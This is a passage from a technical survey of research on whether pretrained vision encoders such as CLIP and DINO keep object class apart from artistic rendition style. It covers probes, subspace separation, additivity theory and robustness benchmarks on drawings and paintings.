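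CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes, provides a test closer to object recognition. Linear probes predicted the attributes with an average R² of 0.39 from DINOv3 and 0.41 from CLIP, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 from their untrained copies. The probe settings probably lowered the untrained networks' scores somewhat, but the gap is still large. It suggests that linear probes can read simple visual properties from random features of ordinary size much better than semantic ones, which makes the objection weaker for object class than for style.

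### Does the Toronto result need an untrained control?

The objection is especially relevant to the Toronto style head because AdaIN styles consist of channel means and standard deviations, which are simple enough that a network may expose them without training. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) showed that a VGG network with random weights could separate the content of one image from the style of another and recombine them. However, they selected the random weights that best reconstructed a reference image.

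Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, dropped that selection step. VGG with purely random weights still transferred style about as well as trained VGG, but a random ResNet-50 failed. The main cause was its residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Removing them brought the random ResNet's results much closer to VGG's.

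Vision transformers, like ResNets, have residual connections, so VGG's success doesn't establish that an untrained ViT-B would expose style. But the ResNet's failure doesn't rule it out. Wang and colleagues trace that failure to a few channels that grow very large and dominate the style-transfer loss, whereas a trained probe can give such channels small weights. There is also some direct evidence that untrained transformers preserve colour. In a test with drawn faces, Kutluozen and colleagues could predict skin colour from an untrained DINOv3 network as well as from the pretrained one, with an R² above 0.85.

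The Toronto study's 88% shows that the embeddings contain linearly readable style alongside class, which is enough to rule out invariance to AdaIN's styles. However, the study reports no untrained control, so the result does not show how much of that style information comes from pretraining. A suitable control would train the same heads on a ViT-B with random weights, using the same training images, and test them on the same held-out paintings.

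Rashtchian and colleagues also had no untrained control, and noted that one would be worthwhile. Its absence matters less for their comparison between encoders than for their absolute scores. Random features might account for some of the 93% to 98% accuracy on known transformations, but they cannot easily explain why CLIP beats MAE by 57 points on held-out styles, especially as CLIP's embedding has fewer dimensions (768 against 1,024).

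## Geometry studies: whether class and style lie in separate subspaces

The Toronto heads recovered class and style from the same embedding, but they may have relied on overlapping directions. Saha and colleagues test for separate subspaces with a square matrix Q that turns an embedding h into three blocks:

Qh = [content, style, residual].

Q may be a permutation of the neurons, a rotation, or an invertible map with a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space.

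An example with two neurons shows the difference. Let c be 1 for a clock and −1 for a butterfly, and let s be 1 for a photograph and −1 for a sketch.

| Activity of the two neurons | Least flexible map that separates c from s |
|---|---|
| (c, s) | Permutation |
| (c + s, c − s) | Rotation |
| (c + s, s) | Invertible map |

In the last row, subtracting the second neuron from the first gives class without style, and the second neuron alone gives style without class. These readings use the directions (1, −1) and (0, 1), which are not at right angles, so no rotation can provide both.

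The difference matters for robustness. The embedding in the last row puts the clock photo at (2, 1) and the butterfly photo at (0, 1), so a maximum-margin boundary fitted to the photos assigns "clock" wherever the first neuron exceeds 1. It therefore misclassifies the clock sketch, at (0, −1), as a butterfly, much as in the sideways-shifted arrangement of the introductory example. With the other two embeddings, the photo-trained boundary classifies both sketches correctly.

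### Training and testing the map

Saha and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and trained Q on 640,000 images, which they made by repainting 800 photographs from the COCO collection in the style of each of 800 paintings. Each image has partners that share only its content (the same photograph in another style) and partners that share only its style (another photograph in the style of the same painting). One contrastive loss pulls together the content blocks of images that show the same scene and pushes apart those of other images. A second loss does the same for the style blocks of images that share a style.

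The test set combines 100 new photographs with 100 new paintings, so each image has 99 partners with the same content and 99 with the same style. The researchers look up each image's nearest neighbours within one block at a time and compute two scores:

CM = (scene accuracy in content block − scene accuracy in style block) / scene accuracy in content block

SM = (style accuracy in style block − style accuracy in content block) / style accuracy in style block

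Scene accuracy is the share of neighbours that show the same scene as the query, and style accuracy is the share in the same style. A score of 0 means neighbours match the query on the attribute equally often with either block, and 1 means they never match with the wrong block.

Two ratios measure separation using the 99 nearest neighbours in each block. The style ratio is the number of same-style images among the neighbours in the style block divided by the number in the content block. The scene ratio is the number of same-scene images among the neighbours in the content block divided by the number in the style block. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

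These results are for Swin Base, a vision transformer that processes an image in local windows. CM and SM are for the single nearest neighbour.

| Map | CM | SM | Style ratio | Scene ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.75 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 0.31 | 0.86 | 16.1 | 5.3 |

No assignment of neurons to blocks separates content from style. A rotation separates them partly, and an invertible map does much better.

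Even the best map leaves a lot of content in the style block. A CM of 0.31 means that the nearest neighbour in the style block shows the same scene 69% as often as the nearest neighbour in the content block. Each pairing of scene and style appears in only one test image, so a neighbour cannot match on both. If the nearest neighbour in the content block always showed the same scene, the nearest neighbour in the style block could have the same style at most 31% of the time.

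Paintings with nearly identical styles probably explain some of this, and may also explain some of the Toronto style head's errors. The scene ratio of 5.3 fits this explanation, because it covers 99 neighbours, so a few near-duplicates affect it less.

### Results for 22 encoders

Saha and colleagues repeated the analysis on 21 other encoders. The table gives each family's range, with the style ratio before the slash and the scene ratio after it. It omits two entries that the paper lists as zero, because zero doesn't fit the other scores for the same encoders.

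| Family | Encoders | Permutation | Rotation | Invertible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 4 | 1.1–1.2 / 1.0–1.1 | 5.4–7.6 / 2.5–3.3 | 9.2–16.1 / 4.9–6.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 3 | 0.9–1.1 / 1.4–1.7 | 5.2–7.4 / 2.6–3.4 | 12.9–15.3 / 6.3–10.1 |
| VGG | 4 | 1.4–2.1 / 0.9–1.1 | 3.5–5.2 / 1.4–1.6 | 9.9–14.0 / 2.9–3.8 |
| ViT | 4 | 0.9–1.0 / 1.0 | 2.4–6.4 / 1.5–1.8 | 4.0–17.0 / 2.8–5.4 |
| DINO (ViT) | 2 | 1.7–2.1 / 1.4–1.6 | 5.1–6.5 / 2.3–2.9 | 14.0–14.2 / 7.7–8.9 |
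| ResNet | 5 | 1.1–1.4 / 1.0–1.1 | 1.0–1.2 / 1.1 | 1.1–1.3 / 1.1–1.2 |

The two DINO encoders were trained by self-distillation, and the other 20 are standard networks trained with cross-entropy. The comparison includes no contrastive, MAE or image-text encoders, so it covers only two of the five pretraining objectives.

DINO separates the attributes better than cross-entropy ViTs of the same size, though the training data may also have differed. With an invertible map, the scene ratio is 7.7 for DINO's ViT-B and 2.8 for the cross-entropy ViT-B. For the smaller ViT-S, the ratios are 8.9 and 5.0. Architecture makes a larger difference. ConvNeXt and ResNet are both convolutional networks trained with cross-entropy, but one separates content from style well and the other hardly does.

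The researchers suggest that ResNets encode style in a form less suited to linear separation. But content doesn't separate in ResNets either, and both ratios are close to those the method produces for Swin Base with randomly shuffled labels. The researchers report a single learning rate for all their rotations and invertible maps, so Q may have failed to train on ResNet features. Shen and colleagues told styles apart with a linear classifier on a ResNet-50, although theirs was pretrained with SwAV.

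It is also unclear why invertible maps do better than rotations. Content and style directions may be oblique, as in the last row of the two-neuron example. Or the map may shrink content directions within the style block, as the Toronto style head can, whereas a rotation cannot change lengths. In a check with different block sizes, some maps stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another, but the separation also appeared with maps that stretched directions far more evenly.

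Several controls suggest that Q finds structure already present in the embedding. The separation disappears when the labels are shuffled. On handwritten digits repainted in 100 styles, the method separates content from style but not content from digit category, which is the correct result because the content of the image determines the digit. However, the vision controls do not include an untrained encoder, so they do not rule out that random features may also support linear readouts.

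The learned blocks also work on images unlike the paintings used in training. Given an object's silhouette, the content block is much better than the style block at finding a line drawing of the same object. For pictures that combine one object's outline with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin, the content block matches by shape and the style block by texture, although the content block also matches texture well. The silhouette test is the closest to recognising a drawing, but it compares two simplified renditions and involves no photograph.

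### What retrieval shows about removing an attribute

Saha and colleagues describe their tests as causal, and their abstract reports that content and style dissociate under ablation. The word "causal" fits their experiments on recurrent networks, where they set one block to zero at every time step, map back to the original coordinates with the inverse of Q, and let the network continue its task.

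For image encoders, the researchers only look for neighbours within a block. This shows what each block contains on its own, but they don't run a classifier on embeddings with a block removed. The results therefore can't establish that a classifier would still recognise a clock without the style block, or fail without the content block. The researchers propose this kind of test as a next step.

The missing test matters because a direction can be readable and orthogonal to another without the network depending on it, as one of their recurrent networks shows. This network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue indicates which one to report. Linear regression finds a single direction for each kind of evidence, with an R² of 0.77 for motion and 0.76 for colour, and the two directions are almost orthogonal. Deleting either direction changes accuracy by less than half a percentage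 point. Deleting a larger motion subspace, found with an invertible map, lowers accuracy on motion from 87% to 51% but leaves accuracy on colour at 84%.

### When transfer requires right angles

Uselis and colleagues approach separation from the opposite end. They assume that classifiers already generalise to combinations missing from their training data, and derive what the embeddings must then look like. The encoder is fixed, and a separate linear classifier predicts each concept, such as class or style. They impose three requirements:

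- *Divisibility.* For every combination of concepts, some region of the embedding space receives all the right labels.
- *Transferability.* Classifiers trained on any permitted subset of combinations label every combination correctly.
- *Stability.* Classifiers trained on different permitted subsets give every image the same probabilities.

Their Proposition 1 covers concepts with two values and classifiers trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy. With k concepts there are 2ᵏ combinations. The result holds under either of two rules about the permitted subsets. One rule permits every subset of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The other permits subsets with one starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single concept. If the three requirements hold, then

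z(c₁, …, cₖ) = u₁(c₁) + … + uₖ(cₖ),

where cᵢ is the value of concept i and uᵢ(cᵢ) is a fixed vector for that value. Changing one concept also moves the embedding at right angles to the movement caused by changing any other. For class and style, the formula is the same as m + a(class) + b(style) in the introductory example, with m absorbed into the other two terms.

With only class and style, k is 2 and both rules permit the same subsets, namely any three of the four images. The proof for this case is short.

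Gradient descent on separable data approaches the maximum-margin boundary. We can scale the class score so that it is +1 at the margin on the clock side and −1 at the margin on the butterfly side. If the butterfly sketch is missing from training, the butterfly photo is the only butterfly, so it must lie on the margin and score −1. Each of the four images likewise lies on the margin when the other image of its class is left out. Because of stability, all these classifiers are identical, so both clocks score exactly +1 and both butterflies exactly −1. The class score therefore doesn't depend on style. By the same argument, the style score is +1 for both photos and −1 for both sketches, whatever the class.

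A maximum-margin boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the two groups it separates. Without the butterfly sketch, this line runs from the butterfly photo to some point P on the segment between the two clocks. Without the clock sketch, it runs from some point P′ on the segment between the two butterflies to the clock photo. Both training sets give the same classifier, so the two lines have the same length and direction.

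The style score is at its maximum at a photo, so it cannot rise along the first line, which starts at a photo, or fall along the second, which ends at one. Since the two lines are the same vector, the score changes by the same amount along each, and that change must be zero. P is therefore the clock photo and P′ the butterfly photo, so the step from butterfly to clock runs exactly along the class direction. Repeating the argument with the sketches gives the same vector. A photo and a sketch of one object also have the same class score, so the step between them is perpendicular to the class direction, and the four images form a rectangle.

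Uselis and colleagues prove the converse as well: a rectangle, like the original arrangement in the introductory example, guarantees transferable and stable classifiers.

However, an encoder can recognise objects in new styles without forming a rectangle. A style-invariant encoder recognises the sketches perfectly but fails the divisibility requirement, because no classifier can recover style from its output. Accuracy also survives a small sideways shift if both sketches stay on the correct side of the boundary, but the shift changes the probabilities and so violates stability. Every permitted training set also contains at least one sketch, whereas ImageNet-R is meant to test models trained only on photographs.

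Stability is the least realistic of the three requirements, and the proof relies on it heavily. Uselis and colleagues construct embeddings in which linear classifiers read every combination perfectly, even though a sum of one vector per concept explains as little as 32% of the variance. They call stability an idealisation and suggest relaxing it in future work. They also note that in the theorem only the classifiers are retrained, whereas real encoders learn from one particular dataset.

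A second result is that linear classifiers for k concepts need at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has. For example, three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few. An encoder with 768 outputs therefore has more than enough dimensions for class and style.

### How nearly additive real embeddings are

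To test pretrained encoders, Uselis and colleagues estimate the vector for each concept value by averaging the centred embeddings of all images that have it. They then add up the vectors for each image and calculate

R² = 1 − Σ‖embedding − sum of concept vectors‖² / Σ‖embedding − mean embedding‖².

Before doing so, they keep only the directions that linear probes for the concepts use and rescale them to equal variance. Without rescaling, one large direction can dominate the score. In one of their examples, an embedding with no information about one of its two concepts scores 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after. An intermediate score can therefore mean that every concept is partly additive, or that some are fully additive and others are not.

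The encoders belong to the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, including DINOv2 and DINOv3. The main tests use three datasets. PUG-Animal has rendered animals with varying backgrounds, sizes and surface textures, dSprites has simple coloured shapes, and MPI3D has objects that vary in shape, colour, position and camera height. R² for the pretrained encoders is between 0.4 and 0.6, which is well short of 1 but higher on every dataset than for a randomly initialised CLIP-type network, where it is between 0.12 and 0.42.

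In the orthogonality test, the average absolute cosine between estimated concept vectors is 0.09 to 0.12 for different concepts and 0.53 to 0.55 for values of the same concept. The random network's average for different concepts is 0.32, so pretraining makes different concepts more nearly orthogonal. Their average cosine is still higher than the roughly 0.03 expected by chance in 768 dimensions.

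The high cosines within concepts are less informative, because centring produces some of the similarity. The centred vectors of a two-valued concept always point in opposite directions, which gives an absolute cosine of 1. Three equally distant values give 0.5. The gap between cosines within and across concepts is much smaller for concepts with many values. On ImageNet-AO, a set of images labelled with an adjective and a noun, CLIP ViT-L/14 has an average cosine of 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between nouns and adjectives. Object classes and rendition styles are probably more like these many-valued concepts than like size or position.

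Near-orthogonality is compatible with Saha and colleagues' finding that rotations separate content and style only partly, because a small overlap can matter when one attribute varies much more than the other. If two scenes are 6 units apart along a content direction that has a cosine of 0.1 with a style direction, they differ by 0.6 along the style direction, which is enough to obscure a style difference of 0.5 between two paintings.

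Uselis and colleagues then ask whether more additive embeddings generalise better. They train linear probes on 10% of the combinations and test them on combinations absent from training. Probes tend to be more accurate on encoders with a higher R². This trend holds for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, although it flattens where accuracy is already near its maximum.

This correlation supports the theorem only indirectly. Better encoders may have both more additive embeddings and more readable concepts, without one causing the other. The probes also affect R², because the researchers compute it on directions the probes select, and it rises as the probes get more training data. However, the correlation also appears on PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO when text encoders supply the probe weights, so probe training alone is less likely to explain it. R² is only loosely related to whether an individual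 image gets the right label, since some images with a very low R² do and some with a high R² do not.

The evidence also leaves gaps on rendition style. The comparison includes no MAE or cross-entropy encoders and no contrastive encoders trained on images alone. Most of the test images are synthetic, and none of the main datasets varies the manner of depiction, although PUG-Animal's three surface textures come close. Measuring R² on images that show every object class in every artistic style, such as the Toronto images, would be a more direct test.

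### Whether an appearance change is the same step for every image

Under the additive formula, the same change of appearance moves every embedding by the same vector. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) ran a related test in *DiRGeo*, using gradual changes to photographs. Each sequence has ten frames, in which an image becomes steadily blurrier, noisier, brighter, more compressed or more strongly tinted, or an object appears, enters, grows or changes colour. They froze CLIP, DINOv2 and a ViT-B trained with labels, then trained a small network to predict from each frame's embedding which way the embedding would move next.

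They tested the predictions on new images with two measures. Reverse accuracy is the share of steps for which the predicted direction fits the real step better than it fits the same step reversed. Shuffled accuracy is the share for which it fits the real step better than it fits a step of equal length from another image undergoing the same change. Chance is 50% for both. The table gives the range over all encoders, layers and changes of each type.

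| Type of change | Reverse accuracy (%) | Shuffled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image appearance | 84.8–100 | 76.0–100 |
| Object in the scene | 64.1–92.7 | 56.5–78.2 |
| Controls, such as a meaningless blob | 67.6–99.8 | 59.5–82.7 |

The high reverse accuracy means that appearance changes move embeddings in predictable directions in all three encoders. The shuffled accuracy is evidence against the simplest additive account, in which a change such as blurring moves every embedding along the same fixed vector. If that were the case, another image's step would fit as well as the real one, and accuracy would be near 50%. The steps must therefore vary with the image or with how far the change has progressed. Some of this variation may come from scaling every embedding to length 1, which turns straight paths into curves on a sphere.

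The controls produce similar scores, so a predictable direction does not show that the encoder has recognised anything meaningful. Ahtesham and Zhong also compared the directions for different changes at the same embedding. In early layers, the cosines between the directions for inserting an object and changing an object's colour are between −0.04 and 0.01. Like the cosines between class and domain in SwAV's embeddings, these are no larger than chance would produce in a space of this size.

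In three models with quite different pretraining objectives, the directions for inserting an object and for having it enter the frame start out similar and diverge in later layers. Between the fourth and twelfth layers, their cosine similarity falls from 0.66 to 0.25 in CLIP, from 0.81 to 0.16 in DINOv2 and from 0.74 to 0.15 in the supervised ViT. The study includes no artistic styles, and its tints and blurring alter a photograph much less than redrawing it would.

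### Factorisation and invariance

An encoder can protect class from style by reducing the effect of style or by confining it to other directions. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measure the two strategies separately. For a property such as lighting, they define

invariance = 1 − V / T, and factorisation = 1 − V′ / V.

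V is the variance in the embedding when only one property changes, and T is the total variance when everything changes. V′ is the part of V that lies along the main directions in which the embedding varies when the other properties change.

Applying these definitions to the style of the four images in the introductory example gives the following scores.

| Arrangement | Invariance to style | Factorisation of style | Sketches the photo-trained boundary gets right |
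|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Shifted sideways | 0.08 | 0.80 | 1 of 2 |
| Invariant | 1 | Undefined | 2 of 2 |

Invariance is nearly the same for the original and shifted arrangements, although only one of them transfers perfectly. Factorisation detects the sideways shift, but its score of 0.80 still seems high for an embedding that misclassifies half the sketches, because accuracy depends on the size of the shift relative to the distance between classes.

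Lindsey and Issa first applied the measures to recordings from two areas of the macaque visual system, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which comes later in processing. Both factorisation and invariance were higher in IT than in V4. They then rotated the average responses to each object in the recorded data, so that differences between objects lay along the directions in which responses to a single object varied most. This left invariance and the total amount of each kind of variance unchanged, but it sharply reduced the accuracy of a linear decoder for object identity. Because only the angles had changed, this result is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that geometry matters for reading out class. The test is severe, though, because the rotation aligns the two kinds of variation as closely as possible.

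For artificial networks, they created 4,000 images by varying the lighting, background, object pose or camera viewpoint of 100 scenes. The models included cross-entropy networks, contrastive ones such as SimCLR and MoCo, and others trained on tasks such as colourising images. Trained networks factorised all four properties more strongly than an untrained ResNet-50. Training usually increased invariance to background and lighting but reduced invariance to pose and viewpoint. So networks trained to recognise objects, or to match variants of one image, generally keep some information about other properties, and tend to encode it in directions that interfere less with the rest of the embedding.

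The lighting changes are the closest of the four to a change of style, but they consist of random shifts in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. SimCLR and MoCo train on much the same shifts, and on crops like those used to simulate changes in viewpoint, so their scores may not carry over to unfamiliar renditions.

Across 12 sets of neural and behavioural data from monkeys and humans, models with stronger factorisation predicted the data better. Invariance was linked to better predictions only for background and lighting. Saha and colleagues' blocks show a related division in human brain scans, where the style block better predicts activity in early visual areas and the content block better predicts activity in later ones. Resemblance to a brain does not measure robustness, however. Lindsey and Issa describe their evidence as mainly correlational, and they did not test whether networks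 with stronger factorisation lose less accuracy when tested on drawings instead of photographs.

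## Benchmark comparisons: which pretrained encoders recognise drawings and paintings

Benchmarks for robustness to rendition style measure how often a classifier built on an encoder correctly identifies the object in a drawing or painting. The two main test sets are ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

### Scores with a photo-trained classifier

Researchers usually train a linear probe on ImageNet's photographs and test it on the renditions. The table below gives the accuracies in per cent. The figures for OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP), iBOT, DINO and MAE come from *DINOv2* (2023), and the rest come from *DINOv3* (2025).

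| Encoder | Pretraining objective | Training images | Parameters | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | Cross-entropy | 3–4 billion | 22 billion | 94.3 | – |
| Perception Encoder (PE) | Image-text matching | 5.4 billion | 1.9 billion | 92.2 | 71.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | Mainly image-text matching | 10 billion | 1 billion | 92.2 | 71.8 |
| DINOv3 | Self-distillation | 1.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 91.1 | 71.3 |
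| OpenCLIP | Image-text matching | 2 billion | 1.8 billion | 87.8 | 66.4 |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation | 142 million | 1.1 billion | 81.1 | 65.4 |
| iBOT | Self-distillation and masked prediction | 14 million | 0.3 billion | 51.0 | 38.5 |
| DINO | Self-distillation | 1.3 million | 0.09 billion | 37.0 | 25.5 |
| MAE | Masked autoencoding | 1.3 million | 0.6 billion | 34.4 | 21.9 |

These rows can't be read as a ranking of training objectives, because the models also differ in training data, network size and image resolution. The ViT-22B score comes from a separate evaluation with a slightly different method. Some models also combine several objectives. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) combines image-text matching with captioning, then adds self-distillation and masked prediction for the last fifth of training. DINOv2 and DINOv3 add masked prediction to the original DINO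 loss.

Image resolution alone can change a score by more than the difference between two training objectives. A large ConvNeXt trained with cross-entropy scores 58.4% on ImageNet-R with images 256 pixels wide and 46.6% at 512 pixels. Scores for the same model also vary between papers. The ViT-L version of DINOv2 scores 79.1% in the DINOv3 paper but 74.6% in *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024).

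Even so, the scores track training data more closely than training objective. The encoders that score above 90% include one trained with cross-entropy, one trained by self-distillation and two trained mainly by image-text matching, and all of them learned from more than a billion images. DINO and MAE learned only from ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs, and they score 37.0% and 34.4%. The standard ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, trained on the same photographs with cross-entropy, scores 36.1%. The table includes no masked autoencoder trained on web-scale data, so we can't tell from it whether MAE would match the top encoders if it had that much data.

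At equal network size, encoders trained with the same kind of objective can differ as much as encoders trained with different kinds. Among ViT-B encoders, SigLIP 2 scores 80.6% on ImageNet-R, DINOv3 76.7%, and PE and DINOv2 68.4% each. Among ViT-L encoders, SigLIP 2 scores 89.2%, DINOv3 88.1%, PE 87.7% and DINOv2 79.1%. PE trails DINOv3 by 8 points at the smaller size but by less than half a point at the larger. The smaller PE's score may be lower partly because its input resolution was well above the one it was built for.

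Accuracy on photographs is a poor guide to these differences. The DINOv3 researchers trained a large ConvNeXt to imitate their biggest encoder and compared it with the same architecture trained with cross-entropy. At 256 pixels, the cross-entropy network scores slightly higher on ImageNet photographs with corrected labels (89.6% against 88.9%) but much lower on ImageNet-R (58.4% against 81.3%). This difference comes from training, but the data may be responsible as well as the objective. The cross-entropy network learned from about 14 million images, while the other learned from an encoder trained on 1.7 billion. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026), which uses the same data as DINOv3, describes the main collection as balanced to cover the visual concepts found on the web, so that collection probably contains many drawings and paintings.

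### Separating the encoder's errors from the classifier's

HaoChen and colleagues' comparison of classifiers showed that a low score under distribution shift can come from the probe's decision boundary as well as from the encoder. This is simple to check for image-text encoders, because their text encoder can supply a second set of classifier weights. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports zero-shot accuracies for three of the encoders that the DINOv3 researchers tested with probes. The table gives the probe's accuracy first and the zero-shot accuracy second.

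| Encoder | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE, 1.9 billion parameters | 89.3 / 85.4 | 92.2 / 96.5 | 71.9 / 76.5 |
| SigLIP 2, 1 billion | 89.1 / 85.0 | 92.2 / 96.6 | 71.8 / 77.4 |
| EVA-CLIP, 18 billion | 87.9 / 83.8 | 85.2 / 95.7 | 64.0 / 74.7 |

The photo-trained probe is about 4 points better on photographs and 4 to 11 points worse on renditions. The two tests use different image resolutions for SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, but the same resolution for PE, which also shows this pattern. The embeddings therefore allow a class boundary that works better across styles than the probe's. The probe seems to rely on cues that help with photographs and fail elsewhere.

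Prompts may explain part of the zero-shot advantage. Some of the standard ImageNet prompts mention drawings, origami or embroidery, and the classifier averages the text vectors from all the prompts. The weights for "clock" therefore draw on descriptions of clocks in many styles, whereas the probe learns only from photographs. Zero-shot and probe scores on ImageNet-R measure different kinds of generalisation, and a table that mixes them will favour image encoders paired with a text encoder.

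Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, separate the two sources of error for encoders without text. They freeze the encoder after training, then fit one linear classifier, or head, on the original data and another on a small amount of data from the new distribution. They define

head bias = accuracy on new data with the new head − accuracy on new data with the original head,

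shift sensitivity = accuracy on original data with the original head − accuracy on new data with the new head.

Adding the two gives the ordinary drop in accuracy under distribution shift.

In one test, each image joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. During training, 0 always appears with a car and 1 with a plane, so either half is enough to predict the label. In the new data the pairing is random, and the task is to name the vehicle. A second test uses coloured shapes, where colour perfectly predicts shape in training but not at all in the new data. The other two tests are more realistic. One is detecting breast cancer in tissue scans from a hospital not in the training data, and the other is classifying satellite images, scored on the worst-performing region.

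The researchers compared supervised training with three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and several autoencoders. The table gives average accuracy on the new data, first with the original head and then with the new one.

| Test | Self-supervised | Autoencoders | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, paired with digit | 51.3 → 86.1 | 50.6 → 79.9 | 50.7 → 51.5 |
| Shape, paired with colour | 33.4 → 82.7 | 33.4 → 52.5 | 33.3 → 44.0 |
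| Tumour detection | 81.0 → 89.8 | 55.2 → 86.9 | 79.4 → 86.8 |
| Satellite images | 22.3 → 29.6 | 15.5 → 22.8 | 28.7 → 35.6 |

With the original head, all three kinds of encoder score at chance in the first two tests (50% and 33%), so an ordinary benchmark would have rated them equally bad. The results with the new head show that the self-supervised encoders had kept information about the vehicle and the shape, while the supervised encoder had largely discarded it. This makes sense, since the digit or the colour alone was enough to minimise the supervised loss.

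Unsupervised training has much less of an advantage on the realistic tests. Supervised encoders score highest on satellite images with either head. Shi and colleagues stress that supervised training has the greatest shift sensitivity on these images, at 37.7 points, against 9.1 for self-supervised training and 5.0 for autoencoders. But the supervised encoder scores 73.3% on familiar data and the autoencoders 27.8%, so the autoencoders had far less accuracy to lose.

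None of these datasets contains drawings or paintings, and the autoencoders reconstruct whole images, whereas MAE reconstructs hidden patches. ImageNet also lacks the artificial link between class and style that drives the first two results, because nearly all its images are photographs. The study's method is more useful than its ranking, because applying it to ImageNet-R would show how much of MAE's 34.4% reflects missing class information rather than a badly placed decision boundary.

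### The Toronto line-drawing test

Researchers at the University of Toronto compared raw embeddings, which avoids the need for trained heads. They used 475 photographs of scenes, such as offices, with ten versions of each scene ranging from a line drawing to the untouched photograph. To make the line drawing, they extracted the photograph's edges and used an image generator to turn the edge map into a coherent drawing. For the intermediate versions, they blended the edge map with increasing amounts of the photograph and let the generator follow the lines less closely.

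The test checks whether an image's nearest neighbour belongs to the same scene category, and whether it shows the same scene. Among ViT-B encoders, category accuracy on the line drawings is 97.9% for DINOv3, 93.5% for SigLIP, 80.2% for BEiT3, 60.8% for an encoder trained with cross-entropy and 25.5% for MAE. Accuracy at finding the exact scene is lower, at 59.8% for DINOv3 and 0.4% for MAE.

DINOv3 ranks above the cross-entropy encoder in the Toronto comparison, whereas Lowe and colleagues found that cross-entropy ranked above DINO on ImageNet-R, producing the clusters that best matched object class. Training data may explain the difference. Lowe and colleagues compared encoders trained on ImageNet, while in the Toronto comparison DINOv3 was trained on 1.7 billion images and the cross-entropy encoder on the larger version of ImageNet. Because the Toronto comparison controls the architecture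 but not the data, the 72-point gap between DINOv3 and MAE can't be attributed to their training objectives alone.

As in the clustering studies, raw distances may understate the class information in MAE's embedding. MAE's internal attention features stay fairly similar between a photograph and a drawing of it, so the network seems to preserve the layout without producing an embedding useful for retrieval.

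The test is also limited as evidence about drawings in general. Its drawings keep the photograph's exact outlines, which a human sketch may simplify or distort. The university's description does not specify whether a drawing's possible neighbours are photographs, other drawings or both. If drawings can match other drawings, an encoder can get a high category score without matching drawings to photographs.

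### Training data as the rival explanation

CLIP's robustness attracted attention because it combined a new objective with a new dataset. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, set out to separate the two. They measure effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicts:

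effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ImageNet),

where β is a curve fitted to models trained on ImageNet. If ImageNet-trained models with 70% accuracy on photographs typically score 35% on renditions, a model that scores 70% and 60% has an effective robustness of 25 points. The adjustment matters because better classifiers tend to do better on shifted data too.

Their main experiment holds the images fixed and changes only the supervision. They recovered the original titles, tags and descriptions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr, then trained one ResNet-50 to match images to this text and another to predict class labels. On most of the shifted datasets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the two kinds of model had roughly the same accuracy for a given ImageNet accuracy. Neither came close to the robustness of the original CLIP. Starting from the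 original CLIP's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

However, the models trained with captions were weak. The best caption format gave 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. With scores this low, any benefit from language would be hard to detect.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion with more varied images. Fang and colleagues trained SimCLR on 15 million Flickr images without using the text, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted datasets. A CLIP model trained on the same 15 million images with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Contrastive training on ImageNet photographs alone, with SimCLRv2, SimSiam or SwAV, gave little or no effective robustness. So neither language nor a contrastive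 loss seems to be enough without varied images.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested which part of the variety matters. They labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a web-scraped collection of captioned images, as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of their 200 million LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. They then trained CLIP on only the 57 million images classified most confidently as natural.

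The table gives average accuracy in per cent for CLIP models with the same ViT-B/32 network and the same number of training images. The researchers cleaned the test sets too, because several, including ImageNet-R, mix photographs with renditions.

| 57 million training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
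| Random LAION sample | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Removing renditions from the training set cuts accuracy on renditions by more than half and leaves accuracy on natural images intact. The ratio between the first and last rows is similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs does not close the gap over this range. An earlier study by some of the same researchers removed near-duplicates of test images from LAION and found that CLIP still generalised well, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the images in that pruned training set were renditions.

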